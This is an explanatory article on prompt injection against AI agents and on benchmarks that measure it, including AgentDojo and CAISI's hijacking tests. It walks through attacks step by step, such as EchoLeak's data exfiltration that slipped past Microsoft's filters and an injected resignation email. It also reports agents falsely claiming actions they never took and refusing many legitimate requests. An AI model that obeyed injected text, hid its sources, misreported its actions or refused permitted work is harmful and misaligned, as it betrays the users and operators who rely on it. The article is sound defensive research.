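# Prompt injection as a cognitive security property: how AI agents are tested before deployment

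## What prompt injection is and what a test of it consists of

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of those from its user or its operator (the company that set it up). The attack does the most damage against AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Someone who hijacks an agent can make it forward files or send money, so developers try to measure how susceptible it is before they release it. Some researchers treat the problem as one of cognitive security, which means protecting a system's reasoning from manipulation through inputs it may legitimately receive, while others blame the design of the system around the model.

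Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for a trick that Riley Goodside had shown the day before on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Developers would build a translation service, for example, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the customer typed and sending both to the model as one string. Goodside typed a new instruction in place of the text to translate, and GPT-3 followed it, even when the fixed instruction warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison, a programmer, took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Three days after his post, a recruitment startup put a GPT-3 bot on Twitter, and strangers got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

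### One stream of text

Agents still join their input into one string of text, but the string is now much longer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The program around the model first gives it the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing rules, and the user's request. The program may add documents from a database. The model may then write out some reasoning. Next it names a tool and fills in the details of the call. The program executes the call and appends the result to the same text, and the loop starts again. After a few rounds, much of that text may be web pages, files and messages that strangers wrote.

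Separators in the text mark which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but they don't by themselves make the model treat those parts differently. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how this differs from a database. A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

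Training models to respect the separators helps, but not enough, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation. In training data, separator and style always go together, since text marked as the user's looks like a question and text marked as the model's reasoning sounds like analysis. To separate the two, the paper wraps identical passages of ordinary web text in five role markers and uses them to build probes that detect, from the model's internal state, which role it attributes a text to. When injected text imitated a role, the probes showed that the model represented it as that role. Willison highlights the paper's finding that rewording the attacks to look less like what a given marker usually encloses cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would find that both versions say the same thing.

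### From a request to a hijacked action

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of the loop going wrong in Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attack came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for such weaknesses.

1. The attacker sends the user an email. Its text contains an instruction to the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Nothing happens yet.
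2. Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
3. The agent looks through the inbox in the course of that job, and the planted email enters its context, the text from which the model predicts its next action.
4. The context now holds two requests. The model treats the planted one as authoritative.
5. The agent sends the resignation letter. It never writes the out-of-office reply.

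The text the attacker inserted is the payload, and the place it sits, here an email in the inbox, is the entry point. The attacker did not need to steal a password, because the user had already given the agent the power to send email, and the agent used it.

In indirect prompt injection, the payload is in content that the agent reads during its task. In direct prompt injection, the user types the payload, usually to override the operator's rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most people who tried prompt injection were attacking their own copy of a chatbot. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and found that instructions hidden from the person viewing a web page could steer the chatbot when it read the page. They also foresaw attacks on email assistants, including a worm that could spread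 if an assistant that reads and sends mail passed the payload on to other inboxes. One of their cases doesn't fit neatly into either kind. A user copies text containing a payload from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, so the person who enters the payload is also the victim.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreaker tries to get past a model's safety training, typically to obtain forbidden output for his own use, such as instructions for making a drug. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's definition of prompt injection, which requires that someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Attackers often use injection to trigger an action that is harmless in itself, such as sending an email, which breaks no content rule. A model could refuse every request for a drug recipe and still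 forward its user's tax documents to a stranger, so a good score on jailbreak tests is weak evidence that a model resists injection.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, which found the attack and is the research arm of a firm that sells protection for AI systems. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files and chats and putting the closest matches into the model's context. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they could carry out the attack by sending the employee an email.

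Copilot first had to retrieve the email, so the researchers made it long, split it into sections under headings an employee might ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the payload in each. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier for injected instructions, but the email got past the classifier because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Once in the model's context, the payload directed the model to find the most sensitive information there and attach it to a web address on the attacker's server.

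Getting the data out was harder. Copilot stripped external links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers then asked for an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without a click. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, which let the data reach the attacker. The payload also instructed Copilot never to mention the email, so the victim would have had no hint of where the odd answer came from.

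EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything, but the victim does have to ask Copilot a question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, lists occasional use of Copilot among the attack's assumptions. By its timeline, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked this way. EchoLeak is therefore a researchers' demonstration, though an impressive one, since it beat several defences in a product that thousands of companies used. It shows that such an attack can work, but tests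 are needed to measure how often attacks succeed with different wordings and against different agents.

### The parts of a test

Any test of prompt injection has to fix five things. The table sets out both attacks as if they were test cases.

| Part | Resignation email | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task | Draft an out-of-office reply | Answer an employee's question |
| Entry point | An email in the inbox | A long email that Copilot retrieves |
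| Harmful goal | Send a resignation letter | Send sensitive data to an outside server |
| Attacker | Automated; sees the agent's reasoning; revises after each simulated try | Outsider; can send email but cannot query Copilot |
| Success check | The letter goes out | The data arrives at the attacker's server |

The attacker's row is the easiest to neglect. OpenAI's automated attacker could try a payload on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning and revise the payload before committing to it. No outsider has that much help. Some tests give the attacker even more, providing the model's internal parameters, which can be used to compute an effective payload. Of 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 28 assumed no such access. The number of tries matters too, because an attack that fails once may succeed later. A low success rate is therefore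 weak evidence of safety if the attacker knew little and tried only once.

Tests also differ in what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues compare several public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. AgentDojo, which gives agents simulated tools, checks the state of the simulated environment after the run. InjecAgent looks for a particular tool call, BIPIA uses another language model to judge the output, and OpenPI searches the output for a given string. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems of several agents, has a separate checking program for each attack. A privacy attack succeeds only if the sensitive information leaks, and an attack meant to exhaust the agent succeeds only if the run times out or uses up its retries.

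A test's result depends partly on how it defines a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies two checks to the same 130 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The strict check measures harm done, so an agent that tries to pay the attacker but sends the money to the wrong account counts as having resisted. The relaxed check measures whether the model was taken in, so it counts the same attempt as a success for the attacker. The relaxed figure is probably more useful for deciding whether to release an agent, since an agent that gets the account number wrong has avoided harm only by luck.

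A check must also monitor the place where the attack would be visible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research agent with access to a user's Gmail. The agent's own servers sent the request that carried the stolen data, so a check that monitored only the user's browser could have missed it.

### Attack success rate and utility

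Two numbers summarise most tests. *AgentArmor* (2025) writes them as plain ratios:

- attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks × 100%
- utility = user tasks completed ÷ user tasks set × 100%

Researchers measure utility without an attack (benign utility), with a payload in place (utility under attack), or both. Suppose a tester gives three agents the same ten tasks, once without a payload and once with one.

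| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| B, refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Agent B has an attack success rate of 0%, but its utility is also 0%, and an agent that did nothing would get the same scores. Most people would deploy Agent C, a choice they could justify only by looking at the utility columns.

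Real defences tend towards B. *CT0* (2026) reports an agent that completed 23 of 32 tasks when nobody attacked it, while attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard, a component that screens for attacks, cut the successful attacks to 4 of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of the 32 clean tasks. With another guard, 2 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 of the 32 clean tasks. A fixed pattern-matching filter stopped every attack, so anyone who saw only the attack figures would have chosen it, but the agent finished only 18 of 64 attacked tasks with the filter, against 42 without any guard. Wang and colleagues found the same with a defence called Progent, which they tried on GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model. Of the defences they compared, Progent allowed the fewest successful attacks that switch the agent to an unauthorised tool, but utility fell below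 30%. The agent also ran faster with Progent than without a defence, because Progent stopped so many tasks early.

Utility under attack counts an unfinished task against an agent even if the agent stopped because it noticed an attack. *ChatInject* (2025) responds to the objection that this is unfair by arguing that the attack success rate already gives credit for stopping, while utility under attack measures whether the user still got the work done. That is reasonable, but an agent that stops only when it meets a payload can get the same scores on both measures as one that stops at everything. Benign utility distinguishes the two agents, which is a good reason to report all three numbers.

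Utility under attack can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the agent may carry out the attacker's instruction and then finish the user's task. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studies attacks designed to produce this behavior. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one such attack succeeded about as often as a conventional one but left utility 11.4 percentage points higher.

An agent can also seem more resistant to prompt injection than it is because it hesitates without refusing. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had an attack success rate of zero under its default system prompt, but run records showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. To reduce the chance of mistaking hesitation for resistance, the researchers wrote a new system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act and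 should not ask for clarification.

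## The proposal to treat prompt injection as a failure of reasoning security

An attack success rate measures how often attacks on an agent work, but not what kind of weakness they exploit. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) locates the weakness in the model's reasoning. Aydin, an independent researcher, proposes a discipline called cognitive cybersecurity, which would protect that reasoning from information crafted to mislead it. In one example, an adversary feeds a financial assistant slanted information over many conversations. The assistant's investment analysis comes to suit the adversary, even though nobody has broken into its servers and every technical check looks normal. Aydin wants organisations to use the new discipline alongside ordinary security measures and safety training.

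### Trust, autonomy and seven kinds of failure

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability, or CIA. Aydin extends each to reasoning. Integrity, for example, requires the system to reach sound conclusions even when someone has designed a permitted input to corrupt them, and availability requires answers good enough to use. Aydin then adds trust and autonomy, the "TA" of the title. Trust means that people have good grounds to believe the system's output, which requires traceable sources, realistic estimates of uncertainty and checks against independent information. Autonomy means that people keep their own judgement when they rely on the system. An interface that makes them pause before they confirm something helps with this.

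EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, gives some idea of how useful the additions are. The data theft was a breach of confidentiality in the traditional sense. The payload also instructed Copilot to keep the email out of its answer, which was an attack on trust in Aydin's sense. A test that checked only for leaked data would miss that second attack.

Under these five properties Aydin lists seven categories of vulnerability.

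| Category | What goes wrong | What the experiment measured |
|---|---|---|
| Authority hallucination | The model invents citations or credentials | Whether the publication identifiers it cites exist |
| Context poisoning | Biased information gradually shifts its stance | Change in stance over ten turns |
| Goal misalignment loops | It meets neither of two conflicting goals | Deviation from a preset target |
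| Identity confusion | It adopts a role or credentials it shouldn't | How it identifies itself |
| Source interference | It treats a false claim in its context as fact | Share of planted claims it repeats |
| Cognitive-load overflow | Excess information buries what matters | Length, readability, density of actionable items |
| Attention hijacking | Emotional wording changes its recommendation | Change in the frequency of emotional words |

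Not all of these categories are prompt injection. Authority hallucination doesn't need an attacker, since a model may invent sources for any user who asks about a nonsensical topic. Aydin maps the categories to two public catalogues: the Top 10 risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation, and MITRE ATLAS, a list of attack techniques against AI. Identity confusion and attention hijacking both map to OWASP's prompt injection entry. Goal misalignment and source interference map to prompt injection only in ATLAS. Context poisoning comes closest to an attack on an agent's stored memory, but Aydin maps it to data and model poisoning.

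### What 12,180 trials found

The evidence comes from an experiment in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025). It covered seven models, all of them old by now: GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Saba, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 2 9B, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The basic design had three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model received a neutral prompt. In the attack condition, it received a prompt written to trigger one of the seven failures. In the mitigated condition, it received the same attack preceded by a short defensive instruction, or guardrail. Aydin ran each prompt 30 times per model, for a total of 12,180 trials, with 630 to 3,150 per category.

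The guardrails adapt a lesson from *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) that teaches people to reason independently before relying on an AI and to check important information elsewhere before acting. In a randomised trial with 151 participants, people who took a three-minute version of the lesson scored 65.3% on security decisions, against 57.4% for those who did not. Aydin wrote a similar instruction for the models in each category.

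Mitigation effectiveness (ME) compares the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the guardrail:

ME = 1 − (ASR with guardrail ÷ ASR without guardrail)

A positive value means that the guardrail helped, and a negative value means that it backfired. Under attack, Mistral Saba repeated planted falsehoods in 30.3% of cases without the guardrail and in 71.2% with it. Its ME is therefore 1 − 71.2 ÷ 30.3 = −1.35, an increase of 135%. (Elsewhere in the same paper Aydin gives the two rates as 40% and 88%, which would make it −1.20.)

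Aydin's summary of the main finding, that identical defences had effects ranging from a 96% reduction to a 135% increase, combines results from two different defences. The 96% reduction is Kimi K2's result with the guardrail against attention hijacking, while the 135% increase is Mistral Saba's with the differently worded guardrail against source interference. The range also leaves out a larger increase of 271% in Kimi K2's failures in one goal-conflict scenario.

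The finding still holds in a fairer comparison. The guardrail against attention hijacking cut the measured failure by 96% in Kimi K2 and 76% in Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it by 70% in Mistral Saba and 18% in Qwen3. In a scenario that set a concise email against a detailed one, the guardrail cut GPT-4.1 nano's failures by 93% and raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 91%. Each guardrail had only one wording, so some of these differences may be due to phrasing. Even so, the results are good evidence that developers should not assume a guardrail tested on one model will work on another.

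The guardrail against source interference helped no model. Six got worse and Gemma 2 stayed the same. Aydin suggests that the instruction was impossible to follow because it asked models to verify facts against a context that contained the falsehood, and they had no other source to check. Another explanation, from *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a guardrail adds text, and extra text can itself make a model's answers worse. The experiment did not test neutral padding of the same length, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

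### The risk formulas

To turn success rates into risk scores, Aydin uses three steps:

- raw score = E × I × κ
- inherent risk = 10 × (raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)
- residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − ME)

E (exploitability) is the median attack success rate across the seven models without a guardrail. I (impact) is the harm a successful attack does. Aydin calculates κ (kappa), an "architecture modifier", by dividing the 75th percentile of the models' success rates by the median, so it grows when some models do much worse than the median model. The second step, min-max scaling, stretches the raw scores to fill the range from 0 to 10.

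For attention hijacking, the raw score is 0.944 × 1 × 1.029 = 0.971. The lowest raw score among the seven categories is 0.234 and the highest is 0.999. Inherent risk is therefore 10 × (0.971 − 0.234) ÷ (0.999 − 0.234), or about 9.6. The median ME is only 0.02, so the guardrail removes almost none of it. The full results are below. (Small differences from a hand calculation come from rounding.)

| Category | E | κ | Inherent risk | Median ME | Residual risk |
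|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority hallucination | 0.931 | 1.019 | 9.33 | 0.00 | 9.34 |
| Context poisoning | 0.867 | 1.058 | 8.91 | 0.08 | 8.23 |
| Goal misalignment | 0.667 | 1.000 | 5.65 | 0.00 | 5.65 |
| Identity confusion | 0.217 | 1.077 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Source interference | 0.559 | 1.132 | 5.21 | −0.32 | 6.87 |
| Cognitive-load overflow | 0.933 | 1.071 | 10.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Attention hijacking | 0.944 | 1.029 | 9.64 | 0.02 | 9.41 |

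Identity confusion has an inherent risk of zero, although 21.7% of the attacks succeeded, because its raw score is the lowest of the seven categories and min-max scaling always sets the lowest score to zero. Aydin credits the guardrail for the residual risk of zero. But residual risk is a multiple of inherent risk, so it would be zero even if the guardrail had doubled the number of successful attacks.

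The scores also depend on which categories are on the list. Without identity confusion, source interference would have the lowest raw score. Its inherent risk score would drop from 5.21 to 0, and goal misalignment's would drop from 5.65 to about 0.9, even though no model had changed. If a developer halved the attack success rate in every category, every inherent risk score would stay the same. The scores are useful for ranking categories within one set of results, but not for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Multiplying the raw scores by ten would avoid all three problems and give identity confusion 2.3 and attention hijacking 9.7.

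The two categories under OWASP's prompt injection entry have residual risks of 0 and 9.41. Aydin proposes standard deployment for a residual risk below 5 and further architectural controls before deployment for anything above 9, so a team that wanted a single recommendation for prompt injection would get both. Aydin says the thresholds are "provided as illustration only", so they are not meant as tested limits.

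Two of the inputs are also too coarse for a release decision. Aydin sets impact to 1 throughout, so an invented citation counts as much as any other failure, but an agent's failures range from a clumsy summary to an emptied bank account. The median ME also hides the differences between models that the experiment was meant to reveal. If Mistral Saba's own ME for attention hijacking replaced the median, the residual risk would be 9.64 × 1.70 = 16.4, above the scale's intended maximum of 10. With Kimi K2's own ME, it would be 0.4.

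### Cognitive penetration testing

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Aydin's version, cognitive penetration testing, tests the model a developer plans to release on each category under the three conditions to find guardrails that fail or backfire. Aydin also proposes testing source interference and attention hijacking and automatically blocking the release if ME is below 0.2.

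None of the seven models would pass, since none had an ME above zero for source interference. A deeper problem is that the rule measures how much a guardrail reduces successful attacks and ignores how much risk remains. A guardrail that cut successful attacks from 90% to 60% would pass with an ME of 0.33, while one that cut them from 2% to 1.8% would fail with 0.10. A release rule needs a ceiling on the attack success rate. The instruction to retest every guardrail on every model and check whether it does harm is worth keeping.

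The experiment gave models preset text prompts, limited answers to 500 tokens and provided no tools to misuse, so it did not test agents in the sense relevant here. Aydin notes that the trials left out document retrieval, which is how the payload reached Copilot in EchoLeak. The trials also had no adaptive attacker, who would observe the defence and change the attack to suit it, and Aydin accepts that attackers with more resources might do better. A good result would therefore be little evidence of how secure an agent is when it reads a stranger's email and can send replies.

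*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) gives a definition of a successful penetration test that suits agents better. A test succeeds if an attacker with stated abilities can feasibly make the AI behave in a way that defeats one of the system's purposes. In the paper's hypothetical example, a security team's assistant reads planted instructions and downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it. This counts as a success even though no credential was stolen, because the assistant failed at its job. An invented citation would count only if an attacker could cause it and it defeated the system's purpose. Because a model may behave differently from one run to the next, the paper also asks testers to repeat each scenario and report how often it succeeds.

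### Prompt injection as social engineering

OpenAI also compares the model to a person being deceived, but draws more practical conclusions. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions) aimed at conversational AI. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

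OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, the most effective real attacks look less and less like blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. In its example, a 2025 email reported by outside researchers posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, listed some ordinary tasks, and told the assistant that it was authorized to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI argues that filters that classify incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

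OpenAI wants to manage an agent the way a company manages a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the company caps refunds. For an agent, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. It requires that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive data never happen silently. Under this approach, a tester should write payloads as a con artist would, with a plausible sender and a reason to comply, and record whether the agent takes a harmful action without asking the user. In the resignation-letter attack on Atlas, the tester would check whether the agent asked the user before sending the letter.

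There is decent evidence for OpenAI's claim about the most effective attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested payloads that a model had written and refined. Payloads that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its task often worked at the first attempt on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but mostly failed against GPT-5. The payloads that succeeded against GPT-5 worked with the user's task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that plain override instructions made up only 11.6% of successful attacks, the smallest share of any manipulation method. The largest share, 24.5%, went to adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a payload to steer the model and have no obvious counterpart in a scam on a person.

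*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each kind of injection was on real web pages, whereas OpenAI's claim concerns which kind works best. The survey's results seem to count against that claim, since 99% of the roughly 15,400 injections it confirmed tried to override the model's task directly. But the researchers found these injections by searching for 3,963 known injection phrases, many of them variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions, so they would probably have missed a payload written as a polite business email.

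Resisting a scam and resisting an injection may take different abilities. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of simulated payment, shopping, work and other apps, in which a model playing a relative or colleague tries to talk an agent into sending money or revealing secrets. The attacker can only send messages, and it adapts its approach to the agent's replies. In a second condition, it also inserts direct commands to the agent. On the Chinese-language tasks, the commands raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8% but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because they alerted Claude to the attack.

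He and colleagues' results show that a model's score on one of the two defences can be a very poor predictor of its score on the other, so a tester needs both scores. The results don't quite support their conclusion that the defences are independent abilities. If the eleven models are ranked by attack success rate, the order is similar in both conditions, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 (1 would be an identical order). Some correlation is inevitable, since the second condition contains the same social engineering as the first.

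The benchmark also supports Aydin's warning about guardrails for agents that use tools. A safety prompt cut successful scams against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but scams with added commands still succeeded 45.0% of the time. The prompt also cut GLM-5's rate from 61.8% to 36.9%. But GLM-5's false claims to have taken actions, such as calling the police, rose from 187 to 221, while GPT-5.4's fell from 64 to 52. GPT-5.4's low attack figures came with frequent refusals of legitimate requests, 45% without the safety prompt and 55% with it.

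The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with social engineering misleading, and the two differ in at least one important way. A person who falls for a fraudulent email still knows that it came from someone else, but experiments on role confusion have found that a model can represent injected text as if it came from the user, or even as its own reasoning. Training a model to be more suspicious of text from third parties may not help if it doesn't recognize which text comes from them.

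### The inherently confusable deputy

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre places the decisive mistake earlier, when a developer gives a model authority that an attacker could use. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy flaw, but he argues that nobody can fully fix a language model, because it does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He wants developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. If an agent can call tools, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

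He endorses a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the agent in the Atlas example would lose the ability to send mail as the user once it opened the stranger's email, because the stranger does not have that ability. It could still draft the out-of-office reply and leave the user to switch it on. The rule would stop the attack without requiring the model to recognise it, but would make the agent less convenient to use.

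A tester who took this view would begin with the agent's permissions. The tester would list what the agent can do after reading each source of untrusted text, then assume that the model has been fooled and check whether the controls outside it still work. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* proposes recording the "maximum authority crossed". It distinguishes between a model that accepts the attacker's instruction, an agent that attempts the action, a control that blocks the attempt, and an action that goes through. David C would also log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal them.

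David C's position overlaps with OpenAI's, since both want limits that hold when the model is deceived. They differ on how much the model itself can improve. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human worker, while David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His worst-case analysis gives the same result for an agent that falls for one payload in a thousand as for one that falls for every payload, so a developer still needs attack success rates to estimate how often the outer controls will be needed.

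Whether an agent passes can depend on which account of prompt injection the test uses. If an agent believes the planted email and tries to send the resignation letter, but a confirmation screen stops it, the agent would fail a test of the model's reasoning but pass a test of completed harm. Another agent might ignore every payload in the test but be able to send any email without confirmation. It would pass both tests, and David C would still want its permissions cut.

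## AgentDojo: a repeatable test for agents that use tools

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that puts an agent in a simulated workplace, plants a payload in something the agent will read, and then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, an AI security firm, released it in June 2024. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) still called it the most popular benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

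Its closest predecessor, *InjecAgent* (2024), tests a single step. The tester gives the model one tool output that already contains the payload and looks at the tool call the model makes next. The agent never has to choose the tool that fetches the malicious text or finish the user's job, so the test can't show whether an agent still does useful work under attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that InjecAgent covered 1,054 test cases and 30 agents, and that attacks hijacked an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four, though those agents are long obsolete.

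### How the test is built

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated workplaces. Each holds made-up data, such as an inbox or a list of bank transactions, and gives the agent tools to read or change that data. A user task consists of a request, a list of the tool calls that would fulfil it, and a short program that checks whether the agent succeeded. An injection task has the same parts for the attacker's goal. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

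| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | Example request | Example attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
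| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill saved as a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | | |

The UK AI Security Institute has since published a larger version of AgentDojo in Inspect Evals. It has 14 injection tasks in Workspace instead of 6, which brings the total to over 900 pairs.

The two Banking examples make up one pair. To set it up, AgentDojo loads the bank's accounts, transactions and files. Some of the text contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write. Because the list of correct tool calls includes reading the bill, AgentDojo puts the payload there. The standard payload is a fake message from the user, addressed to the model by name, with a request to carry out the attacker's task before the original one.

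The agent then receives the user's request and the descriptions of the bank's 11 tools. It calls the tool that reads files, which returns the bill with the payload inside. The agent may pay the bill, pay the attacker, do both or stop. When the run ends, one program checks whether the agent paid the bill and another checks whether the money went to the attacker. Both programs use the bank's records from before and after the run, along with the agent's answer or tool calls, and return yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a payload that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

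Running all 629 pairs on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, so a developer could afford to repeat the test for every new version of an agent.

### What the three scores can hide

AgentDojo reports benign utility for the user tasks, and both utility under attack and attack success rate for the pairs. These are some of the original results, for models that are now several generations old.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
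|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command R+ had by far the lowest attack success rate, but it also failed three quarters of the ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the payload had fooled them. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, nearly as capable as GPT-4o but far harder to hijack.

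The attack success rate can also miss harm that falls short of the attacker's full goal. One Travel goal requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one but never both, so the attack scored 0%. Success rates also differ greatly between workplaces, which the average doesn't show. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, perhaps because the attacker there controls much of the text the tools return.

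An agent can score low on utility under attack even if the attack didn't influence it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the payload in the bill-paying task replaces the information the agent needs to make the payment, so an agent that ignored the payload would still fail the user's task. The definition of utility under attack also varies. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent finishes the user's task without harmful side effects, while Inspect Evals describes the score without that condition. Under the looser definition, an agent that pays both the bill and the attacker would get credit.

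Benign utility is the simplest of the three measures, but AgentDojo tests it on easy tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with longer tasks, reports that AgentDojo tasks take three steps on average. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent, or a defence added to it, will cope with a task of thirty steps.

A repeatable test should also give similar results when someone else runs it. Inspect Evals compares its own runs with AgentDojo's published leaderboard, using the same kind of payload. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rates were close, at 8.5% in Inspect Evals and 7.3% on the leaderboard. For GPT-4o they were 31.4% and 47.7%, although both utility scores matched to within a point. Inspect Evals uses a later set of tasks and its own program for running the agent, and either could explain the gap. Two AgentDojo scores are comparable only if the testers used the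 same version and set-up, including the entry point. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that moving an identical payload to a different entry point often changed which of two models looked safer.

### The government hijacking tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described tests it had run on AgentDojo, partly with its UK counterpart. The two institutes call the problem agent hijacking, which they treat as a type of indirect prompt injection. They attacked an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks.

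CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how a team from both institutes wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of Workspace user tasks and measured them on Workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because the team had set those tasks aside, tailoring payloads to them can't explain the increase. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

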